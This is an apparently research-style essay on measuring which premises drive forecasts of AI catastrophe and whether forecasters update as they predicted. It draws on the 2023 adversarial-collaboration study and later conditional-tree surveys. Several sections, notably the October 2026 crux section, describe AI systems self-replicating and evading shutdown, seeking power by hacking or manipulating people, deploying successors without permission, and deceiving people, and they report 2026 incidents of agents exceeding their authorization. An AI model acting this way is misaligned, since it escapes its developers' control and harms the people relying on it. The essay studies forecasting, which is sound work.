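About 99% of Nora's forecast comes from the 0.3% chance that she is wrong about slow change. But if an interviewer asks about the steps one at a time, she says 10% each time, so she sounds like Forecaster B, who has five ordinary doubts and no single premise that the forecast mostly depends on. Each step scores 29% of the maximum, while the premise about slow change would score 74%. Granting one step multiplies her forecast by about 10, and giving up the premise about slow change multiplies it by 330.

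The interviewer can tell Nora from B by asking about the steps in order, each on the supposition that the earlier ones have happened.

| Steps already granted | Nora: chance of the next step | Nora: P(U) | B: chance of the next step | B: P(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.1% | 25% | 0.1% |
| One | 12% | 1.0% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Two | 21% | 8.4% | 25% | 1.6% |
| Three | 52% | 39% | 25% | 6.3% |
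| Four | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% |

B's answers stay flat because the steps are independent, while Nora's answers rise because each step that happens is evidence against slow change. After three steps, she would think fast change is more likely than not.

One follow-up question isn't enough. Nora's second answer is 12% instead of 10%, a difference too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation in people's answers. The interviewer has to go on to the third or fourth step, by which time Nora is imagining a world she considers nearly impossible. Her first answers contain a clue that is easier to get. The five single-step probabilities multiply to 0.001%, about 90 times lower than her forecast for U. A shared premise would produce this gap, though an analyst might attribute it to carelessness.

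Answers can also rise because one step may help bring about the next. The interviewer can check by asking about something unrelated to catastrophe that a fast-changing world would make more likely, such as a sudden transformation of the building industry. If granting three steps makes Nora expect that too, her premise is about the world in general, not AI.

Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask for forecasts conditional on several cruxes at once, and they acknowledge that they don't know how participants would react if several surprising things happened. They expect the cruxes to be linked. For example, if testers find power-seeking AI, it is more likely that AI also writes and deploys better AI. Without such forecasts, their data can't be used to tell a forecaster like Nora from one like B. Some of the skeptics sound like Nora. Flint wrote that extinction would need "some of the worst possible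 outcomes" at every step, and the skeptics as a group tended to assume that the world changes slowly.

The 37 questions in the study form 666 pairs, which is too many to ask about every combination. A single chain of five steps needs only four extra questions. The interviewer has to choose the chain, and the one the skeptic offers is probably best. The superforecasters in the conditional-trees study gave forecasts for every combination of four events, so someone could look for rising answers in those data, although worried experts had proposed the events.

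### What the wording leaves out

Both groups in the 2023 study treated instrumental convergence, the supposed tendency of AI systems to seek resources and avoid shutdown whatever their goal, as important to the risk. Two questions dealt with it directly, and both scored zero for the median participant in each group.

One question was whether, by 2030, there would be at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models in different fields independently showing this behaviour. The concerned group put the probability at 65% and the skeptics at 14%. The other was whether at least 40% of a hypothetical panel of 100 evolutionary biologists, complex-systems researchers, neuroscientists and anthropologists would agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue such goals.

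The participants' short comments explain the zeros. Ume, who was concerned, thought such behaviour was not very difficult to demonstrate. Gus, a skeptic, had already reviewed a paper that claimed to show it and expected more such papers. Wesley, in the concerned group, said his answers depended so heavily on who was judging that his forecast was "essentially meaningless". The questions were about what journals would publish and what academics would say, which was not what people were worried about.

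One skeptic's comments are evidence that the idea itself mattered. During the study, this participant raised their estimate of the risk from instrumental convergence to 4% after discussing it with another person and learning that someone's estimate was higher than expected. The published questions about the idea would not have captured this change.

An invented example shows how much lower a proxy question can score than the premise it stands in for. A skeptic whose forecast is 0.1% would raise it to 1% if convinced that real AI systems behave this way, and thinks there is a 5% chance that they do. A question that settled the premise would score about 10% of the maximum. Suppose the interviewer asks about four published examples instead. The skeptic thinks a yes is 80% likely if the premise is true and 60% likely if it is false, because researchers can stage a demonstration. A yes would then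 raise the forecast only to 0.115%, and the question would score 0.2% of the maximum. With ten minutes to answer, most people would write 0.1% again, which would make the score zero.

An interviewer can detect this by asking for two forecasts, one assuming the premise is true and one assuming the question resolves yes. If only the first is far from the headline forecast, the question's wording no longer captures the premise. The interviewer can also ask how likely a yes would be if the premise were false. In the example that probability is 60%, so the question is a poor test of the premise. Two related questions about what AI systems do, on replication and on a shutdown after power-seeking, were relatively strong cruxes in the study. The extra forecasts take time, and the first one depends on a vague statement that nobody can resolve.

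The wording of U can also hide a premise. One skeptic, whose forecast was 0.1%, had focused on the requirement that a collapse last a million years. The skeptic then noticed that an event before 2100 would count even if it led to extinction only in 2120 or 2220, and raised the forecast. Later, the skeptic realized that the economic threshold implied the deaths of at least 85% of the population, and lowered the forecast from 0.3% to 0.2%. The skeptic also gave reasons about AI for both changes, but a closer reading of the definition accounted for part of each. Asking people at the start to describe a borderline case that would count as U takes a few minutes and would catch many such misreadings.

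### Forecasts with many zeros

The lowest forecast in the 2023 study was 0.0000001%, or one in a billion, which was a typing error for one in a million. When correcting it, the participant described the mistaken figure as "one in ten million", which was itself off by a factor of 100. Such mistakes are hard to notice by intuition.

For a forecast of one in a billion, the largest possible VOI is about 0.000000009, some 17,000 times smaller than the median skeptic's score on the group's best question. Percent of maximum should correct for this. An event with a 1% chance that accounted for half of the risk would score about 7%. But to get that score, the person would have to report that the event would raise their forecast from 0.0000001% to 0.000005%. Someone who thinks "still practically zero" and repeats the first number gets a score of zero, so in practice the result depends on how people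 round.

Some skeptics admitted that rounding and hedging had shaped their forecasts. The one who began at one in a hundred million raised the figure tenfold after reasoning about future changes of mind, then tenfold again "with frankly very little in the way of logic". Another worked through a series of questions based on Joe Carlsmith's analysis of AI risk and got a result about a hundredth of their recorded forecast of 0.2%. They had kept the recorded forecast higher because 2100 was too far away to predict, because they disliked forecasting 0%, and because so many significant digits seemed unjustified. They then lowered it only to 0.1%. An analyst could not explain the 0.1% by finding a premise about AI, because this skeptic's reasons about AI supported a much lower number.

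The removal test works better here than VOI because its answer is usually a number people can reason about. Suppose the person who forecasts one in a billion says they would forecast 5% if a certain premise were false. Then they must think the chance that the premise is false is at most one in 50 million. Few people would defend that much confidence in any claim about this century. The forecaster might raise the headline forecast, or explain that several other premises would also have to fail. Either reply is informative. But the interviewer has changed the forecast by asking about it, and a person who feels cornered may pick a larger number just to end the conversation.

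### Reasons people cannot report

All these remedies rely on people knowing what their forecasts depend on. The classic evidence against this is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining a choice often give whatever reason seems plausible, much as an outsider would.

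*Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment on "choice blindness". The researchers asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. People detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and many explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) used a similar trick on written answers to moral questions. Just over half of the participants argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

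Choosing a face takes seconds, whereas the median skeptic worked on the 2023 study for 80 hours, so the forecasters probably knew their reasons better than the people choosing faces did. Careful interviewing also seems to help. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, repeated the photograph experiment but first helped some people recall in detail how they had chosen. Those people detected 80% of the swaps, compared with 33% for the others. An interviewer could similarly ask forecasters to describe how they arrived at their number before asking them to justify it. This takes longer, and even a vivid memory of the process can leave out an influence like the position of the stockings.

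People may also reach the forecast they would like to be true. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) argues that people can do this only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable, so a biased forecast will usually come with plausible reasons. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest motivated reasoning as one possible reason their groups converged so little. But Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning*, argue that common experimental designs can't separate what people want from what they already believe. Someone who distrusts a source will discount its evidence whatever they hope is true. Most of the skeptics would have ignored a change of mind by alignment researchers, which could reflect either motivated reasoning or existing distrust of those researchers.

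Some influences on a forecast might never appear on anyone's list of reasons. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the skeptics tended to spend longer on each question, meet deadlines and answer emails, and some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. If such traits affect forecasts, no conditional question about AI will reveal it. The researchers did not measure personality, so this explanation is only a hypothesis.

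The best check on self-reports is to compare what people said would change their forecasts with what did. In a small example from the study, the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe would stay at 25% if at least 15% of Americans in a 2030 Gallup poll named AI as the country's most important problem. But during the study, rising public and political attention to AI helped persuade one participant to halve a forecast of 60%. Rosenberg and colleagues see a similar inconsistency in the policy questions. Concerned participants often expected to react little to particular policies, but several then reacted to policy news.

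The comparison is not quite fair, because a public alarmed enough to rank AI above every other problem might have lived through a disaster, whereas the 2023 news came without one. People may also respond to a general change of mood that no single policy captures. Still, the gap between 60% and 30% is far larger than the group's median answers on regulation would suggest. McCaslin and colleagues propose a fuller check when their questions begin to resolve in 2030.

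An experiment could give an answer sooner. Researchers could randomly assign some skeptics to read strong evidence against one premise and others to read equally strong evidence against a different one, then see whose forecasts moved. The result would not depend on anyone's account of their own reasons. The experiment would need many more than 11 skeptics, though, and good evidence against premises about the rest of the century is hard to find.

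### Eleven people in each group

Rosenberg and colleagues tested how much their question rankings depended on which 11 people were in each group. They drew many new groups of 11 from each original group at random, with replacement, and recalculated each question's median VOI.

For the concerned group, the question on explosive growth beat almost every other question in all the resampled groups, and the one on alignment researchers halving their estimates did nearly as well. The group's other leading questions, on a war between major powers, autonomous replication and a theoretical solution to alignment, stayed fairly high, but their order is uncertain. The questions on lethal technologies and on a sudden fall in the computing needed for AI came near the bottom in the real data but did about as well as many others in the resamples, so their low ranks may be due to chance.

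The skeptics' ranking is much weaker. Only the question about superforecasters changing their minds stood out, beating each of the others in about 75% of the resamples. The order of the next 18 or so questions is mostly noise. For example, the question on US regulation came sixth but beat the one just below it in only about half of the resamples. So the skeptics' apparent preference for questions about lethal technologies over those about elections or shutdowns could easily disappear with 11 different skeptics.

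Further down the list, the order is meaningless. The question about an AI-controlled robot has a published median VOI of 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ for the skeptics. That figure comes from Flint, whose forecast would be 1.1% whatever the answer, so the true score is zero and the published one is a computer rounding error. Because of that error, the question ranked 22nd, above others that scored exactly zero.

Resampling also can't fix a problem with the median, which shows only what at least half the group shares. If one skeptic had a premise like A's and the other ten did not, a question about that premise would score 68% of the maximum for that person, but the group's median score would be zero. The study's figures suggest that some people may have such premises. The skeptics' best individual questions had a median score of 9.5% but a mean of 16.5%. If all 11 skeptics are included, the five above the median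 must have averaged at least 25%. For the concerned group, the median was 5.3% and the mean 11%.

Part of that difference is probably luck, because each person's best question is the highest of up to 37 scores, and a careless answer can easily produce the highest one. To check, researchers could ask the few people with very high scores about the same premise again in new words. This would take perhaps an hour per person, far less than recruiting a larger group. Anyone whose score stays high has a premise that the group's median would not show.

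## Whether forecasters update as they said they would

A conditional forecast is also a prediction of how the forecaster will update. For example, a skeptic might say they would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1% if testers found that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. An interviewer can check that prediction as soon as the question resolves. If testers do find this and the skeptic stays at 0.1%, the interviewer may have found the wrong premise.

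Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether people make accurate conditional forecasts, and that little evidence exists. One reason for doubt is that forecasters in McCaslin and colleagues' conditional-trees study often began by making the Linda mistake, rating the crux and extinction together as more likely than extinction alone.

### How to score a stated conditional

The simplest method is to ask for a new P(U) when C resolves. The interviewer compares it with the old P(U|C) after a yes, or with the old P(U|not-C) after a no. Riley, a concerned participant in the 2023 study, put the chance of a yes on the replication question at 55%. Riley's forecast of catastrophe was 30%, which would rise to 35% after a yes and fall to about 24% after a no. If testers reported a yes and Riley then said 33%, Riley would have made three-fifths of the predicted change.

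Percentage points work less well near zero. Suppose the skeptic who predicted a rise from 0.1% to 1% actually goes to 0.3%. That is 22% of the predicted change in points, although the forecast has tripled. An alternative is to measure the change in log odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p):

share of predicted update = [log odds(new) − log odds(old)] / [log odds(P(U|C)) − log odds(old)]

The skeptic's share is 48%. A share of 100% means the person moved exactly as far as they predicted, and a negative share means they moved the other way. The formula is undefined for someone who predicted no change, so the interviewer can only report how far they moved.

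One result can't show that a stated conditional was wrong, because P(U|C) is an average over all the ways C could happen. Kim, the skeptic who would go from 0.02% to 5% after a yes on replication, said her update depended on how far the result was "real". Suppose she thought half the possible yeses were real and would take her to 10%, while the other half were toy demonstrations that would leave her at 0.02%. The average is about 5%, as she said, but she would never report 5% after seeing the result. Staying at 0.02% after a toy demonstration would be consistent with her stated conditional.

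An analyst therefore has to average over many people and questions, and should do so in ordinary probabilities. If people predict themselves well, their new forecasts will equal their old conditional ones on average, but this isn't true in log odds. In the invented example, Kim's log-odds share would be 1.13 after a real result and zero after a toy one. The average is 0.57, so she would seem to make only a little over half of her predicted updates, even though she had predicted them perfectly. The log-odds share is useful for describing what one person did, but averaging it would make a group of forecasters who give low probabilities look more stubborn than they are.

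### Other news

Years can pass between the conditional forecast and the answer, and other things will change the person's mind in the meantime. Alice started at 20% and expected to go to 28% after a yes. Suppose that over the next five years, good news about regulation brings her down to 16%, and she would now expect to go to 24% after a yes. If the yes then comes and she says 24%, she has updated exactly as she would have predicted just before it. Comparing her new forecast only with her original ones would suggest that she made half the change she expected.

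The remedy is to ask for the whole set of forecasts again at regular intervals and to score the last conditional forecast made before the question resolved. Even a few weeks between forecasts can matter. In the 2023 data, Yael's forecast of catastrophe is 22.9% where it is listed with the replication question and 17.5% where it is listed with a question about whether a robot could assemble a model car. Both figures come from the same two-month project. This 5.4-point difference is larger than the 3.5 points by which Yael expected to lower the forecast if the replication question resolved no.

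The superforecasters in the conditional-trees study changed even more, with their average forecast of extinction rising almost fourfold in about a year, before any of the rated questions had reached its deadline. On a logarithmic scale, that is more than half of the 10.7-fold rise they expected if all four alarming events happened. An analyst who compared only the first survey with one in 2030 could easily attribute such a rise to whichever crux had resolved.

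Forecasters who predicted that they would not update could serve as a rough comparison group. If skeptics who said a question was irrelevant to their forecasts also change them when it resolves, other news is probably responsible, or else they were wrong about its relevance. These skeptics differ from the other participants in more than this one answer, so the comparison would be weaker than a randomized one.

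Forecasts that depend on a question with a deadline should also change gradually before the question resolves. Yael gave the replication question a 31.5% chance of a yes. If Yael thought a yes was equally likely at any time up to the end of 2030, and there was no yes by the halfway point in early 2027, the remaining chance would be about 19%, and Yael's forecast of catastrophe should have fallen to about 21.5%. Almost nobody would notice a change of that size in their own views, so a "no" is a poor test of whether people update as they said they would.

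The person should give the new forecast before seeing the old one. Otherwise, people who want to seem consistent can repeat what they said in 2023. Paying them for correctly predicting their own later forecasts would make this worse, since they can make the prediction come true by writing down the same number. Once the new forecast is recorded, the interviewer can show the person both forecasts and ask about any difference.

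### The crux questions in October 2026

In 2026, AI companies disclosed incidents in which their agents had gone beyond what they were authorized to do, in some cases by hacking, and companies paused some of their training and testing. Several crux questions are about similar events, but whether any of them has resolved depends on its exact wording. All the questions in the table have deadlines around 2030, and they can resolve yes at any time before then but can't resolve no until the deadline. The figures are group medians from 2023.

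| Question, in brief | Concerned: P(C) | Concerned: P(U) if yes / no | Skeptics: P(C) | Skeptics: P(U) if yes / no | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can replicate itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% | The evaluators, or a panel if they disagree |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% | Open Philanthropy researchers |
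| AI reliably writes long, bug-free programs | 65% | 25% / 16% | 70% | 0.12% / 0.12% | Metaculus's criteria |
| AI writes and deploys better AI-writing software, unasked | 10% | 30% / 20.7% | 2% | 0.21% / 0.10% | Nobody named |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 30% / 17.8% | 5% | 0.20% / 0.12% | Nobody named |
| Enforced international agreements pause AI research for six months | 5% | 9% / 21.8% | 3% | 0.09% / 0.10% | Nobody named |

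The replication question, the study's best convergent crux, resolves yes only if an evaluator concludes, by its own standard of effectiveness, that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. METR qualifies as an evaluator. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, would also qualify if a panel of researchers judged its aims similar to METR's. If several evaluators disagreed, a panel would try to establish what most of them believed. Incidents in which agents break out of a test environment are evidence about some of these abilities, but they don't settle the question without an evaluator's conclusion about all three.

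**Shutdown after power-seeking.** This question is the closest to the events of 2026 and the hardest to settle. It asks whether developers will try "to disable or destroy" one of their own AI systems that cost at least $10 million to develop, by choice or because a regulator forces them to. The system must first have autonomously done at least one thing on a list that includes hacking, taking control of a bank account, manipulating people into acting for it, requisitioning a lot of computing power, and getting round its developers' attempts to restrict it.

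The incidents plausibly satisfy the behaviour condition, because hacking is on the list. A pause is less clearly an attempt to disable the system, since a company that stops a training run, adds safeguards and restarts has arguably interrupted its system without disabling it. But someone who counts switching off the agents involved could say that the question has already resolved yes. The question doesn't specify who decides, so it is best described as disputed. McCaslin and colleagues used the same list of behaviours with a lower cost threshold of $5 million and a deadline of 2050, so anything that satisfies the 2023 question also satisfies theirs.

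The question about AI writing AI requires an AI to write software that is better than it is at writing AI software, without being asked, and to deploy that software without asking permission. Research that a company's models do on request doesn't count, however much there is. The question stays open unless someone documents a case of unrequested deployment, and here too nobody is assigned to judge whether a case qualifies.

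The mathematics question resolves yes if an AI system is responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved problems David Hilbert posed in 1900, or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. "Responsible" means that people found the key pieces of the solution by prompting an AI system, in the judgment of experts at Open Philanthropy. A proof of a special case would not be enough. If a company announced that its model had solved one of the problems, the question would be disputed until mathematicians accepted the proof and the experts decided who deserved credit for its key pieces.

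The coding question asks whether an AI can reliably write bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines before 2030, and uses the resolution rules of an existing Metaculus question. Companies often publish the share of their code that AI writes, but that figure doesn't measure bugs, and people may have corrected the code before using it. The answer depends on "reliably" and "bug-free", which are more open to dispute than the length.

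The question about an international pause requires enforced international agreements that last at least six months, so companies' own pauses do not count, even though news of them can closely resemble the crux. A concerned participant who became much less worried because of a voluntary pause would be reacting to something the study's questions did not cover.

The answers will also show which group forecast the cruxes better. If we treat each group's median as its prediction, as in a reputational bet, a yes on the shutdown question would favour the concerned group by six to one. A yes on mathematics would favour the skeptics by two to one, since they thought it twice as likely. A yes on coding would barely favour either group. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much success on the 2030 questions should count when judging someone's forecast for 2100.

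### Faster timelines and higher risk

Someone can come to expect powerful AI much sooner without changing their mind about how dangerous it is. Participants in the 2022 tournament had reason to revise their expectations about the pace of AI progress. Superforecasters had predicted that an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts had predicted 2030, but the question resolved years before either date.

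Suppose a skeptic gives powerful AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2050, and puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 0.4% if it does and 0.025% if it doesn't. Their overall forecast of catastrophe, P(U), is then 0.2 × 0.4% + 0.8 × 0.025%, or 0.1%. If progress convinces them that the chance of arrival by 2050 is 80%, and their two conditional estimates stay the same, P(U) should rise to 0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 0.025%, or about 0.33%.

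If the skeptic still says 0.1%, the risk they attach to early arrival must have fallen from 0.4% to 0.125% or less. That is less than a third of their earlier estimate, so they have become more optimistic about what happens after powerful AI arrives, although their headline forecast has not moved. They may have a good reason, such as seeing that companies can control their systems better than expected, or they may not have thought about it. An interviewer who asks only for the headline forecast will not learn that their view has changed or why.

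The same calculation helps to interpret a rise in a forecast. Two superforecasters in the conditional-trees study raised their forecasts about fourfold between surveys. After the tournament, the median superforecaster's forecast was also about four times higher when AGI by 2070 was assumed. Shorter timelines alone could therefore explain the two rises, so they are weak evidence that either forecaster had come to see AI as more dangerous. A tenfold rise would be harder to explain this way.

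A follow-up survey should ask when powerful AI will arrive, what the risk would be if it arrived by a given year, and what the risk is overall. If only the expected date has changed, the respondent's premises about control, motives and society's response probably haven't changed.

### When a forecast does not move

Before concluding that someone has failed to update, the interviewer should check whether they ever said they would. In 2023, the median skeptic expected almost no change in their forecast if AI wrote reliable programs or solved a famous mathematical problem. If AI does both and the skeptics' forecasts barely change, they will have done what they predicted. A critic can still argue that these achievements should have worried them, but that is an objection to their conditional forecasts, not evidence that they failed to update as they said they would.

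When a forecaster predicts that an event would change their forecast and it doesn't, the conditional forecast may simply have been wrong. This is most likely when they spent only a few minutes on it. For example, the concerned group's first forecast conditional on escalating warning shots fell by more than half after they spent an hour on it. Forecasters can also update more than they predicted, as several concerned participants did after policy news in 2023.

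The person may instead have replaced the premise with another one. Suppose a skeptic at 0.1% said they would go to 1% if an AI sought power, but stays at 0.1% after one does. By their own earlier numbers, something else must have cut the probability of catastrophe tenfold, and the interviewer can ask what it was. "Developers noticed at once and switched it off" would be a relevant answer, but it would justify a tenfold drop only if the skeptic had expected developers to be slow.

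The written reasons from 2023 let an interviewer tell an old premise from a new one. Hank, for example, had expected people to shut down harmful AI systems. If a successful shutdown after a hacking incident reassured him, he would be applying a premise he already held. Another skeptic might have argued only that AI would have no reason to seek power. If that skeptic now said that power-seeking was harmless because developers could always stop it, the forecast would depend on a new premise. That premise may be true, and changing one's reasons in response to evidence is often sensible. But the interviewer should apply the removal test to it, because the old answers no longer describe what the forecast depends on.

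A question can also resolve yes without the event its writers had in mind. McCaslin and colleagues wrote one meant to capture an AI system doing something bad or deceptive that a fault analysis finds was not a mistake. It resolves yes if any one of three things happens by 2030. Two of these are a finding that an AI deceived people about a plan that caused at least $10,000 of damage, and a public report by a leading AI company that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively. A paragraph in a company's routine safety report could be enough, and a forecaster who had pictured an AI sabotaging its owners would be right not to update on it.

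The reverse can happen too, when a premise falls but the question resolves no. The earliest deadline in the 2024 question set is the end of 2026. The expert's original idea was that AI systems would help to develop AI systems, and AI companies now use their models this way routinely. For the written question to resolve yes, at least two of these three things must happen:

- Journals in the top half by impact factor publish at least three review articles that AI systems wrote alone.
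- At least three apps that AI systems wrote alone are in commercial use.
- More than 70% of the authors of highly cited mechanical engineering papers from 2025 say in a survey that they could not do their current research without AI.

The condition about apps is easy to meet, but the one about articles is hard to verify, because authors who submitted such work might not admit it and someone would have to run the survey. The question could resolve no for lack of evidence even if the expert who proposed it concludes that the event has happened. If that expert then becomes more worried, a scorer who looks only at the official answer will record that the expert updated in the wrong direction.

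A short follow-up interview can separate most of these cases. The interviewer can ask whether the event resembled what the person had pictured, what else has changed their forecast since, and what they would forecast today if the event had not happened. A skeptic who is still at 0.1% might answer 0.01% to the last question. The event would then have raised their forecast tenfold, as they had predicted, while other news lowered it by the same factor.

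Public forecasts offer a second way to check. McCaslin and colleagues opened a series of indicator questions on Metaculus, each with a conditional pair. When an indicator resolves yes, anyone can compare the pair's "if yes" forecast with the forecasts people then make on the extinction question. However, a dramatic event may attract new forecasters. A fair comparison would use only people who had already forecast on both the pair and the extinction question, which could leave very few.
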